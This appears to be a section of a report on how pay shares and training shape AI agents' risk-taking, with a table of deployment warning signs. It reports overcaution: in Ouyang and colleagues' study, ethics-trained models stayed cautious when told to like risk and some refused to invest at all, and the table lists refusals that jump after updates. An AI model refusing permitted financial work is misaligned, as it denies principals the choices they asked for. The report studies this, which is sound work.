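An agent paid a share may treat its own payment differently from its principal's gain. Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models that the tokens from a gamble would go to the model itself, to another AI or to a human. Five of the models treated the recipients differently, and all five were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued a 20-token gamble at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a human, while Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98.

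A model like this could be more cautious with its principal's money than its pay would predict, and cutting its share might then do little to change the risks it takes. The principal could instead tell the model explicitly that it wants risk-neutral choices. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues found that models made reasonable choices for people with different attitudes to risk in simple settings but did worse in complex ones. The instruction therefore needs testing in realistic tasks too.

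Dhoot and colleagues trained models to have a cautious character, and the caution generalised strongly to computing time but only weakly to a user's money. On the benchmark, the weak transfer to money counts as a failure to generalise. For a risk-neutral principal it is closer to a success, because under the character description the models were supposed to follow the user's attitude to risk when handling the user's resources.

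### Training that changes the agent's attitude

Training can change how much risk an AI agent takes even if its pay stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues further trained five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. The models stayed more cautious even when the researchers told them to like risk, and some refused to invest at all.

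The models in this study date from January 2025 or earlier, and many were small. The later GPT models moved towards risk neutrality, which suggests that safety training doesn't make every new model more cautious. A principal who chose a share for one version of a model can't assume that the same share will suit the next.

Developers can also change risk attitudes on purpose. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match preset levels of risk aversion in their investment task, and it matched them with high precision. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of training models to follow CARA, CRRA and other utility functions. Training on pairs of better and worse answers generally worked better than training models to imitate correct answers, which worked especially poorly for CARA.

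In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o to always pick the risky option in multiple-choice questions, and others to always pick the cautious one. The models could then describe their own attitude to risk, although the training examples never described it. Asking an agent about its attitude is therefore an easy first check, but it can't reveal how the agent would respond to a smaller share of its principal's gains.

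Training for risk aversion can also have side effects. In all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models, it increased the preference for immediate rewards over later ones. An agent with this preference might choose a project that pays sooner even if a slower one is no riskier. A test in which every project pays out at the same time would not detect this preference.

### Signs of trouble in deployment

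A principal with many copies of an agent can keep testing them while they do real work. It can randomly give half of them a 0.05% share and the other half a 0.01% share, and limit how much any copy can lose. If each group makes 100 independent decisions, and one group gambles 60% of the time and the other 40%, the difference is nearly three standard errors. The principal should record the options each copy considered, the odds it estimated and the size of its bet, because the principal can't tell a bad decision from bad luck by looking at profits alone.

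Several patterns in those records suggest specific problems.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Bets grow when the share falls | The agent is restoring its own dollar exposure, as a CARA agent does | Limit the size of bets directly |
| Risky bets cluster just below the result at which payment starts | A floor or hurdle spares the agent from further losses | Deduct a share of losses from a fixed fee |
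| The agent refuses even a tiny chance of zero gain | The agent has no other wealth, or fears that failure will cost it its salary | Add a fixed fee and protect the salary after honest failures |
| The agent stops taking good risks after a strong start | Its pay is near a cap, or its utility curve has flattened | Raise the cap or reduce the share |
| Choices stay the same at every share | The agent ignores its pay, is risk-neutral, or is CRRA with no outside wealth | Vary its outside wealth, then test it with a payment floor |
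| Small, steady profits end in a large loss | The agent receives its pay before the losses appear | Measure gains over a longer period and restrict such bets |
| Many copies lose money at once | The copies are making correlated bets | Limit their combined exposure |
| Caution or refusals jump after a model update | New training or a new safety filter | Repeat the original test with the options in both orders |
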